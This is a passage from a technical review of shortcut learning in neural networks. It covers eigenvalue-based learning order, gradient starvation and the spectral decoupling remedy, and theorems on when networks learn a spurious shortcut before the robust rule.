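Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their features sooner. The table gives the formulas' results for two shortcut-consistent clusters, each with a share of 0.475, and two counterexample clusters, each with a share of 0.025. All four centres have length 1.

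| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Without variance, large clusters lead only during training, and small clusters eventually catch up. With variance, the difference in learning speed is smaller, but the large clusters permanently keep more influence. A weight big enough to fit a small cluster would also amplify the random variation in every other example, which under square loss adds more error than the better fit removes. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumed little variance, so it does not show this effect. Lim and colleagues also take the lasting difference in influence as evidence that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning.

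They then trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how closely different labellings matched the leading eigenvectors. Shortcut labels matched better than the true labels, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting what the network predicted, which weakens this evidence. A test with handwritten digits partly avoids this problem. Enlarging a patch in the corner of the images from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels made the patch's labelling match the leading eigenvectors more closely.

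Whether a network learns components one by one also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with an idealised form of the Muon optimiser, which learns all components at the same speed in simple linear networks.

### What counts as simple

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. Researchers disagree on what "simple" means. The definitions in Paren's survey include the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easy the feature is to decode from an untrained network.

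*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, distinguishes spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, from distributional simplicity bias. In the latter, networks learn the average difference between classes first, then correlations between inputs, then more intricate statistics. The paper also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature tend to be simple.

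Lim and colleagues' result fits that last suggestion, since a larger share gives a cluster a larger eigenvalue. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the parity calculation, the rule holds on every example and the shortcut on only 90%, yet gradient descent pushes the network far more strongly toward the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) instead treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it leaves unexplained. At r = 0.95, a shortcut leaves about 0.29 bits per label to describe. If the robust rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it would give the shorter total above about 3,500 examples. The theory predicts such switches from simple to complex features as data increases, and networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. However,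 the theory concerns the size of the training set, not the order of learning within a run.

A bias towards simple functions can also stop a model from ever learning a more complex one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that Transformers tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when one input flips, and that this can stop them learning a more sensitive function from noisy inputs.

### When the shortcut does not come first

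If availability determines which feature a network learns first, a shortcut that is harder than the rule should do little harm. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by stacking pairs of images vertically. The bottom image was the rule, the top image was the shortcut, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. They ranked difficulty by how many layers a network needed before its classification of an image settled.

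When the rule was to tell coats from dresses and the shortcut was harder (aeroplanes and cars), the network had 98.95% accuracy after the researchers blanked out the top image. With an easier shortcut, handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy was 50.75%, about chance. The result was less clear for another easy shortcut, a white patch that competed with handwritten digits. Accuracy there averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

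Difficulty also depends on the architecture. In another of their examples, the position of a white patch reveals whether a digit is odd or even. An ordinary feedforward network learns to use the patch's position, but a network that ignores position cannot. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, a workshop version of the paper, reserves the word "shortcut" for features that are easier to learn than the rule. Under the broader definition, features that are harder than the rule are also shortcuts, but the network does not use them.

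A network sometimes learns the shortcut and the rule at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, based on sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network can learn one term at a time. With a 7-term shortcut and a 14-term rule at r = 0.9, the network learned both concurrently. This affects methods that look for counterexamples early in training, including the one that Yang and colleagues built on their theorem. Such methods worked on parities, but on staircases the overlap between the examples they picked out and the true counterexamples was less than half of the two sets combined.

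Even a linear classifier can learn a shortcut first and the robust rule later. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives how a linear classifier learns from two clouds of points with opposite centres. The same linear rule sets the labels in both clouds, and the shortcut is to predict a point's label from its cloud. The classifier aligns with the shortcut on a timescale of 1/(η(v + Δ)) and with the rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v is the squared distance of each centre from the origin (scaled by dimension) and Δ is the variance within a cloud. In the paper's example, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, so the shortcut's timescale is 161 times shorter. The shortcut classifies 90% of the points correctly, but the classifier later abandons it and aligns almost perfectly with the rule.

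When the two clouds had slightly different rules, the group the classifier did better on could change twice. In one case, a compact group made up 75% of the data and a more spread-out group made up the rest. The classifier did better on the compact group at first, then on the spread-out group, and finally on the compact group again. Jain and colleagues saw a similar switch in a two-layer network trained on photographs. The network did better at first on a group of brighter images, then on a dimmer group that made up 80% of the data.

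## When the shortcut has no exceptions: gradient starvation

The linear classifier in Jain and colleagues' example eventually stopped relying on a shortcut that was wrong on 10% of the training points. If the shortcut is always right (r = 1), no training example reduces the classifier's reliance on it. Every example still strengthens the robust rule, but the example's residual limits by how much, and the shortcut alone can make every residual small. This is *gradient starvation*, in which one feature is learned slowly or not at all because another has already lowered the loss on the same examples.

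Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a public set of photographs, then trained a standard network on the result. The network classified every modified test photograph correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, no better than guessing. It had relied on brightness and learned almost nothing usable about the animals.

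Their theorem is about how often a feature occurs. Suppose every example of one class contains feature A, a share p of them also contains feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some conditions on the starting weights, an input that contains only B then gets a probability of at most

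$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-p\,\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

With p = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, this is 72%, although B identifies the class just as reliably as A. Only examples that contain B contribute to the gradient for B's weight, and A has already lowered their residuals, so B's weight grows at most p times as fast as A's.

If p = 1, the limit is 1 − δ, so the theorem predicts no starvation when both features occur in every example. Yet every photograph had both a brightness and an animal. The researchers explain this by arguing that details such as whiskers are much rarer than the brightness cue. But a difference in size between two features can produce starvation even when both are always present.

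### A shortcut ten times the size of the rule

Take a linear model with two inputs, a shortcut of size 10 and a rule of size 1, both of which always have the label's sign. If the shortcut's weight is b and the rule's weight is a, the margin is m = 10b + a on every example. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = q, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 10\,q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

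Starting from zero, b is always ten times a. The shortcut contributes 10b = 100a to the margin and the rule contributes a, so the shortcut supplies 100/101 of the output throughout training. The margin grows at the rate 101q, which gives

$$m + e^{m} - 1 = 101\,t.$$

Without the shortcut, the margin is just a, and the same calculation gives a + e^a − 1 = t.

| Time | Margin | Residual | Rule's weight | Rule's weight with no shortcut |
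|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.083 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.57 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.27 |
| 29.6 | 8 | 0.00034 | 0.079 | 3.3 |
| 1,612 | 12 | 0.000006 | 0.119 | 7.4 |

The push on the rule's weight is q, which starts at 0.5 with or without the shortcut. The shortcut slows the learning of the rule only by making q shrink sooner. When the margin reaches 4, at a time of about 0.57, the rule's weight is 0.04. Without the shortcut, it would be 0.27 by then.

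After that, the residual is close to 1/(101t). It never reaches zero, so the rule's weight keeps growing, but roughly as log(101t)/101 instead of log t. This growth is too slow to be useful in practice, since the weight would reach 0.27 only at a time of about 4.5 billion.

The network still learns the starved rule, but only weakly. If we reverse the shortcut at test time, the margin is −100a + a and every prediction is wrong. If we remove the shortcut, the margin is a and every prediction is right, although at a = 0.04 the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.51. In photographs, irrelevant variation can easily outweigh such a small contribution, and the network also has to build a detector for the animal before it can give that detector any weight.

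The rule ends up with even less weight under square loss. Training stops when the margin reaches 1, which leaves the rule's weight at 1/101, or about 0.01. Without the shortcut, the weight would have reached 1.

### The formal definition and its theorem

*Gradient Starvation*, which shares three authors with the 2018 paper, gives a general account. It treats a very wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of how far its parameters θ have moved from their starting values. The margin direction ∇m_i of each training example i then stays fixed during training. If these directions are the rows of a matrix M, its singular value decomposition is

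$$M = U S V^{\top}.$$

Each column of V is a *feature*, a direction in parameter space at right angles to all the others. The singular value s_j is the feature's strength, and U_ij is the amount of feature j in example i. The squared strengths are the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. The network's *response* to a feature adds up the margins, weighted by how much of the feature each example contains:

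$$z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\, m_i.$$

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the response to j at the end of training:

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

This definition needs training to have an end. Logistic loss alone doesn't provide one when the network can fit every example, because the margins then grow forever. The paper therefore adds weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². Training ends where the data's push balances the decay, which gives

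$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i q_i\,\nabla m_i, \qquad z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\,q_i.$$

The final response to a feature therefore depends on the residuals of the examples that contain it. If another feature shrinks those residuals, the response to the first feature shrinks too.

The main theorem covers two features in this linear regime, with two classes, logistic loss and weak weight decay. The first example contains mostly feature 1 and the second mostly feature 2, with a small overlap δ between them. If feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2. This happens because the overlap lets feature 1 raise the second example's margin too, which lowers the residual that learning feature 2 depends on. The proof is approximate because it keeps only terms up to first order in δ.

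The paper illustrates this with two training examples and a larger overlap of 0.6. The strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6 while that of feature 2 stays at 2. If we set λ = 1 and solve for the end of training, the response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62 and the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16. The theorem gives only the direction of this effect, which is modest here.

Applying the theorem to shortcuts takes some care because it assumes that the examples have little in common, whereas in a typical biased dataset most examples in a class share the shortcut. The theorem also defines features as singular directions, which may not match what we would call the shortcut and the rule. In the linear model above, every row of M is (10, 1), so there is only one singular direction, which combines the shortcut and the rule. That model shows how one input can shrink another's gradient,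 but it isn't an instance of the theorem.

The definition also concerns the end of training rather than the gradients along the way. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that, despite its name, *Gradient Starvation* doesn't explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

### Spectral decoupling

The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

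$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,f(x)^2.$$

The paper's intuition is that a network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Penalising confidence reduces the benefit of the first option.

The mathematical argument compares the residuals at the end of training. With weight decay, they satisfy

$$\log\frac{1-q_i}{q_i} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j K_{ij}\,q_j, \qquad K = U S^2 U^{\top}.$$

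The matrix K links each example's residual to the residuals of all the others, and the strong features dominate K. With the output penalty, the condition becomes

$$\log\frac{1-q_i}{q_i} = \frac{q_i}{\lambda}.$$

Each example now has its own equation, which no longer contains the strengths. The left-hand side is the margin, so every example ends at the same margin m, the solution of m(1 + e^m) = 1/λ. For λ = 0.01, m is 3.36. The argument requires a network flexible enough to set each training output independently.

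The paper's first test of the penalty used points arranged in two crescents and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, which is the closest the paper's experiments come to a shortcut without exceptions. The network now relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but the output penalty did.

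The researchers also tried the penalty on the noisy two-class version of Colored MNIST, where colour points to the wrong label in most test images.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Unlike spectral decoupling, invariant risk minimization requires information about which part of the training data each image comes from. The network trained on grey images has no colour to use, so its 73.0% accuracy is roughly what is achievable from shape alone.

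The penalised network had still learned colour. On coloured images without digits, where colour still pointed to the wrong label, ordinary training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both networks were relying on colour. (The network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, about chance.) But the ordinary network made these predictions with near-certainty, and the penalised network made them with much less confidence. Shape could therefore outweigh colour in the penalised network when digits were present.

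This fits the paper's view that the harm lies in what the network fails to learn. Its example is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Learning to follow the arrows does no damage by itself, but a network that can predict every move from them does not need to learn chess. The paper also notes that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature still works at test time.

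On CelebA, where the rarest group is blond men, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses the group labels during training, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

A method designed to stop starvation may improve accuracy on counterexamples even if starvation didn't cause the failure.

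Both image datasets contain training examples that contradict the shortcut, so these results don't test a shortcut with no exceptions. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour disagrees with the label on about 15% of the training images. Without such exceptions, the penalty may not make the model rely more on the rule. In the linear model with a shortcut of size 10, a penalty of λ = 0.01 stops training at a margin of 3.36, but both weights still grow in the same proportion. The rule ends with a weight of 0.033 and still supplies 1/101 of the output.

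The penalty acts on the total output, whichever input produced it, so it can favour the rule only if the shortcut gives some examples a larger margin than others. In the crescents, the horizontal coordinate did this because some points lay close to the dividing line and others far from it. Counterexamples make the margins differ much more, since the shortcut gives them a negative margin.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument with a linear model. The training data have a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, a rule of size 1 that is always right, and many coordinates of noise. At test time the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training did worse than chance on the test data, while spectral decoupling reached 100% accuracy.

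Yet these data violate the theorem's assumption that the input vectors of any two examples are nearly at right angles, with an inner product much smaller than 1. Here, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus a noise term, so the theorem can't explain why the penalty worked. Puli and colleagues argue that it worked because it encourages equal margins on all examples, which the rule gives but the shortcut does not. Other losses that discourage large margins also reached 100% in their linear experiments, which supports this explanation. They attribute the underlying problem to ordinary training's tendency toward large margins (*maximum-margin bias*).

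Lim and colleagues show that controlling margins isn't always enough either. A strong penalty keeps the outputs near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and adding a squared penalty to a straight line gives a parabola, like square loss. They prove that, as the penalty grows, the weights of a linear network approach the same proportions as under square loss. Those proportions can still favour the shortcut, as they did for large clusters of examples with some variance. *Gradient Starvation* conjectured that networks trained with square loss are more robust because they avoid starvation. Lim and colleagues' result suggests that avoiding starvation in this sense would not rule out shortcut learning.

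Tuning is a further problem. On Colored MNIST, the researchers chose the settings for every method with access to the test environment, and they warn that such access can't be assumed in general. This matters a lot here because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A network that learned both features and weighed them ideally for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score 10% at test. So better learning of shape can't by itself explain the 68.4% test accuracy. The network must also have given shape more weight than the training data justify, since its training accuracy was 70.0%, well below what colour alone offers.

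One of the tuned settings was the step at which to switch on the penalty, which was 450 of 2,000. Ordinary overfitting began at about the same step, so it might be possible to choose this setting without test data.

The CelebA result used a more flexible penalty, (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², which pulls the output towards a target γ. Each hair colour had its own strength λ and target γ, and the researchers picked the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Calculating that accuracy requires gender labels, so the labels were used to choose the constants, though not in training itself. Separate constants for each class can also make a network more likely to answer "blond" overall, which would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

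### Later tests and the state of the account

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods with standard training, using the same network for every method on a given dataset. They averaged accuracy over groups, so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. On CelebA, spectral decoupling scored 88.6%, the best result of any method, and standard training scored 80.3%. On a set of questions about photographs, spectral decoupling scored 46.9% and standard training 44.8%. They ran these two comparisons only once.

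They also built Biased MNIST, in which seven properties, including background colour, texture and the shapes around the digit, each match the digit 70% of the time. Spectral decoupling scored 41.3% on it and standard training 42.0%. On CelebA, the methods did better on blond faces but worse on other faces, which the researchers took as a sign that the methods were shifting predictions towards one group instead of learning the intended feature. This strengthens the doubt about the four constants.

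In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) added a shortcut to images of prostate tissue. They cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that the cuts suggested benign tissue. In the test set, every cancerous image had cuts and no benign image did. The simple penalty did no better than weight decay. The version with four constants raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%. Networks trained with cuts in every image reached 87.5%. But the researchers had tuned the constants on the test set, and small changes to them reduced accuracy significantly.

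Results without a planted shortcut were more encouraging. Pohjonen and colleagues' penalised networks scored up to 9.5 percentage points higher at detecting prostate cancer and COVID-19 in data from outside the training set. These gains support using the penalty in practice, but they are weaker evidence about starvation because the cause of the original errors was unknown.

Researchers still use the account in 2026, often to explain results they obtained in other ways. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* uses it to explain why networks rely on coarse patterns in images and neglect fine detail. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites it among several studies of competition between features, along with work by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar.

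*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tested this more directly by tracking gradients in networks that combine several kinds of input, including images. With one shared loss, the dominant input quickly reduced the common residual, and the gradient reaching the image part of the network faded early. A gradient can also fade because a network has finished learning, so the more informative evidence is that adding a separate training signal kept the learning going. In some designs, part of the fading came from shared layers that all signals had to pass through.

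*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a different account, based on game theory. Each training example is a player whose payoff depends on how well its gradient aligns with the batch's average gradient. The paper assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features, and derives that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the robust rule. That randomness can matter only if the examples' gradients point in different directions. In the linear model with a shortcut of size 10, they all point in the same direction, so the batch size would make no difference and the robust rule would be starved of gradient either way.

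## When the shortcut has exceptions: how it delays the robust rule

Counterexamples prevent this kind of starvation. As long as training keeps supplying new ones that the network misclassifies, the gradient towards the rule stays at 4r(1 − r) times its normal strength instead of fading. The network should therefore still learn the rule, but later. Qiu and colleagues measured the delay on data where they could set both r and the difficulty of each feature.

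### Parities and staircases

Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the label, another determines the shortcut, and any remaining positions are irrelevant.

The rule and the shortcut are either both parities or both staircase functions. A staircase function outputs +1 if the sum of its terms is zero or more and −1 if the sum is negative. For the string +1, +1, −1, the parity is −1, but the staircase terms are +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1, so the staircase function outputs +1. The difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the number of inputs for parities, but only polynomially for staircases.

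The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and every batch contained 64 newly drawn strings. Qiu and colleagues measured training time in epochs of 10,000 strings. They considered the rule learned when the network's correlation with it reached 0.95 on test strings where the shortcut carried no information. They define this correlation as twice the accuracy minus one, so the threshold is 97.5% accuracy. For comparison, they trained networks at r = 0.5, where the shortcut carries no information in training either.

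### How long the rule takes to learn

Every shortcut tested delayed learning of the robust rule, and simpler shortcuts delayed it more. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the rule caused a substantial delay. With parities, repeated runs differed widely when r was high and the shortcut was complex, but with staircases they hardly differed.

Simpler shortcuts delay the rule more, even though the factor 4r(1 − r) doesn't depend on the shortcut's complexity. Qiu and colleagues explain that the network learns simpler shortcuts sooner, so the weakened gradient lasts for more of the training. As a rough illustration, suppose the rule alone would take 100 epochs, progress is proportional to the gradient, and r = 0.9, which makes the factor 0.36. If the network learns the shortcut at once, the rule takes 100/0.36, or about 278 epochs. If it learns the shortcut at epoch 50, the remaining half of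 the work takes 139 epochs instead of 50, for a total of 189. If it learns the shortcut at epoch 90, the total is 118.

The effect of r looked like a threshold, with learning time changing little up to about r = 0.8 and then rising steeply. With parities, learning slowed further above r = 0.9. Even at r = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the rule perfectly.

The paper suggests two causes for the threshold. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the rule's only when r is high enough. But for the parities the paper mostly uses, its formula for the first gradient step puts that point much too low to explain the threshold. With a four-input shortcut, a ten-input rule and 21 inputs in total, the point is at about r = 0.52.

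The other suggestion is that a shortcut is harder to unlearn when r is high. The slowdown factor is a simpler explanation. If learning time is proportional to 1/(4r(1 − r)), it is 1.04 times its value at r = 0.5 when r is 0.6, 1.6 times at 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. This curve has no threshold, but it is so flat at first and so steep later that measurements at a few values of r could easily suggest one.

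### Why parities give separate phases and staircases do not

Training has two distinct phases when the shortcut depends on four inputs and the rule is a ten-input parity. The network's agreement with the shortcut rises sharply early on, while its agreement with the rule stays near zero until much later. With staircase functions, the network learns the shortcut and the rule over the same period.

The difference comes from whether learning part of a feature improves the network's predictions. Any nine of a parity's ten inputs together carry no information about the label, so learning part of the rule doesn't help. In a staircase function, x₁ alone partly predicts the label, so the network can learn x₁ first and then improve by adding x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃.

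The first inputs of two staircases can also have similar correlations with the label, even if one staircase is twice as long. At r = 0.9, the correlation is 0.25 for a 7-term shortcut and 0.21 for a 14-term rule. By contrast, the initial gradients of the two parities differ by the factor of 16 given earlier.

Theorists describe this difference with *leap complexity*, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once to make progress. It is 1 for any staircase and 10 for a ten-input parity. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) gives it as 2 for XOR, which indicates whether two inputs differ and is a two-input parity with its sign reversed.

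Staircases don't always produce such an overlap. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) combined an 8-term rule with a single-input shortcut at r = 0.9. The shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.8, about three times that of the rule's first input, and a network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the shortcut. Training with Adam led to more use of the rule. According to Qiu and colleagues, popular image benchmarks such as Waterbirds and Colored MNIST resemble the parity case because their shortcuts are much easier than their rules.

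### A theorem for XOR with a one-input shortcut

Qiu and colleagues' theory describes the first gradient step and then skips ahead to a network that has already learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training continuously from random weights, for a simpler pair of features. In their XOR task, each input has d values. The label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they match, the shortcut is x₃, and the other d − 3 values are noise. (Both papers use the symbol λ, but it means r in Qiu and colleagues' paper and 1 − r in this one.)

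The theorem builds on a result for training data without a shortcut. Glasgow proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn XOR in about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The number of training examples it needs is proportional to d, apart from factors of log d. Learning XOR is hard because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, and when the weights are small and random, the gradient gives almost no information about how to change them. Glasgow's result shows that this much training is enough without a shortcut. If a network with the same amount of training fails once a shortcut is present, we can't attribute the failure to too few examples.

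Each hidden neuron has a weight for every input and one output weight. When the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, the neuron is active and multiplies that sum by its output weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training of such a network into three phases. In the table, θ is the size of the starting weights, and the phase lengths leave out constant factors.

| Phase | Length in steps | Shortcut | Rule |
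|---|---|---|---|
| Sign alignment | √(log d / d) / η | Takes the same sign as the output weight in every neuron | Barely changes |
| Exponential growth | log log d / η | Grows until it determines nearly all predictions | Grows too, but from far behind |
| Slowdown | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Keeps growing, but ever more slowly | Stays small |

**Sign alignment.** A neuron with a positive output weight raises the network's output whenever it is active. It therefore helps if the neuron is active when x₃ = +1, so gradient descent increases its weight on x₃. If the output weight is negative, gradient descent decreases the weight on x₃. About half the neurons start with the wrong sign on x₃, but their weights on any single input are so small that these signs soon change.

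**Exponential growth.** Once the signs agree, the weight on x₃ and the output weight grow exponentially, because increasing either one makes the other grow faster. The rule also grows exponentially at this stage, and the shortcut doesn't yet slow it down. But the shortcut has a head start, because gradient descent pushes on the weight for x₃ even when that weight is zero, whereas its push on the rule is roughly proportional to how much of the rule the neuron already contains. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the head start is a factor of about √d, or 100 for strings of 10,000 values.

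By the slowdown phase, nearly all shortcut-consistent examples have a margin close to some value γ, and nearly all counterexamples have a margin close to −γ. The residual on shortcut-consistent examples is about e^(−γ), so it falls as the shortcut grows. The rule's growth depends on this residual, so it slows too. At the end of this phase, γ is about log log d.

The three phases together take about log(d)/η steps, which is as many as the network would need to learn XOR if the data had no shortcut. After these steps, its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on shortcut-consistent examples and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples, where C is a positive constant. Accuracy on counterexamples therefore tends to zero as d grows.

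The theorem's condition that the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d comes from the last phase, where the shortcut's weight w grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} \approx w\left(r - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right), \qquad \tau = \eta \times \text{number of steps}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the shortcut's label. The shortcut stops growing when this probability reaches r, which happens when e^(−γ) is roughly equal to the share of counterexamples, 1 − r. Since γ climbs to about log log d, e^(−γ) falls to about 1/log d. The shortcut therefore keeps growing until the end only if the share of counterexamples is smaller than about 1/log d.

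The 1/log d in this condition falls very slowly, from 0.22 at d = 100 to 0.07 at d = 1,000,000. These numbers aren't cutoffs, because the theorem describes the limit of large d and leaves constants unspecified. The first two phases don't need the condition, so LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut is learned first for any fixed share of counterexamples below one half. They prove the later suppression of the rule only when that share shrinks toward zero as d grows.

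### A constant share of counterexamples

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained small networks with ten hidden neurons on strings of 100 values, using batches of 5,000 new examples. When the share of counterexamples was large enough, the weight on the shortcut rose exponentially and then fell. Around step 500, several neurons learned the rule, and the margin on counterexamples went from negative to positive. The networks eventually classified both the counterexamples and the examples that fit the shortcut perfectly, though they didn't fully lose the shortcut.

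The paper attributes the fall to overshooting, in which the shortcut grows past the point where its growth rate is zero and the rate turns negative. This explanation is doubtful because, in the paper's own one-neuron model, a shortcut without a competing rule approaches that point smoothly and never passes it. A better explanation, from a remark in the appendix, is that a growing rule lowers the shortcut's best weight.

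The one-neuron model also gives an estimate of how long the rule takes to catch up. Let the shortcut start at its best margin, γ* = log(r/(1 − r)), where its weight is √γ*. If the rule starts with a small weight w₀, it grows at the exponential rate given earlier, R = 2r(1 − r)γ*, and reaches the shortcut's weight after a time τ*:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{R}.$$

In this model, the margin on counterexamples is proportional to the rule's weight minus the shortcut's, so the network starts getting counterexamples right when the rule's weight exceeds the shortcut's.

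With a counterexample share of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.01, the shortcut's margin is log 9, or 2.20, so its weight is 1.48. The rule's weight has to grow 148-fold to match it. The logarithm of 148 is 5.00, and dividing by the growth rate of 0.396 gives a crossing time of 12.6 units. With a share of 0.01, the rule's weight has to grow 214-fold. The logarithm of 214 is only slightly larger, but the growth rate is just 0.091, so the crossing takes 59 units.

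| Counterexample share | r | Shortcut's margin | Rule's growth rate | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 21.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 10.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 |

One unit of time is 1/η steps, so at the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, the crossing would come after about 250 steps for a share of 0.1 and 1,180 steps for a share of 0.01. A starting weight ten times smaller would delay the crossing by 5.8 units of time for a share of 0.1 and 25 units for a share of 0.01.

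The formula is useful only when the shortcut is fairly strong, as the first row of the table shows. With a share of 0.4 the shortcut is nearly useless, yet in the model the rule takes longer to catch up than with a share of 0.1. At a share of 0.5 the model's growth rate would be zero and the network would never learn the rule, which contradicts Glasgow's theorem. The error arises because the model sets the neuron's output weight equal to its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut also leaves the rule with a weak output weight.

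It rests on several other simplifications:

- A single neuron contains both features and stands for the whole network. In the simulations, the rule and the shortcut ended up in different neurons.
- The shortcut starts at its best margin. Getting there takes extra time, about 12.5 units for a share of 0.1 and 11 for a share of 0.01 if the shortcut's weight also starts at 0.01.
- The calculation ignores the rule's effect on the margins. That effect becomes important shortly before the crossing and shifts it by an amount that doesn't depend on the starting weight.
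- Training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

LaBonte and Muthukumar needed only an upper limit on the rule's growth to show that it stays small, but the model treats an adjusted version of that limit as the actual growth rate. Proving that the rule catches up would require a lower limit, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

### Dominance for a while, recovery later

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the shortcut rather than the rule, while Qiu and colleagues find that it eventually learns the rule even at r = 0.99. These results are compatible because they concern different lengths of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only about the first log(d)/η steps, whereas Qiu and colleagues held r fixed and kept supplying new strings until the network had learned the rule.

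The crossing-time formula suggests how the two fit together. After the first two phases, the rule's weight is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of roughly √d, so log(1/w₀) grows like ½ log d. If the share of counterexamples is constant, the crossing time is about log(d)/(2R), which is proportional to the time needed for XOR alone, but with a larger constant when counterexamples are rare. If their share shrinks faster than 1/log d, R also tends to zero, so the crossing time grows faster than log d and the crossing comes after the theorem's deadline. This argument is only as reliable as the one-neuron model, but it agrees with the theorem, the simulations and the parity experiments.

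The papers also seem to disagree about whether networks learn the shortcut and the rule in separate phases. LaBonte and Muthukumar say their work supports the finding that shortcut and rule learning overlap, because the two are entangled during sign alignment and when the share of counterexamples is constant. But sign alignment takes up a vanishing fraction of training as d grows, and the rest of the theorem describes a network that learns the shortcut and not the rule. We would expect this from the parity experiments, since a single input is much easier to learn than XOR. The overlap on staircases has a different cause, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

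### Deep networks and finite datasets

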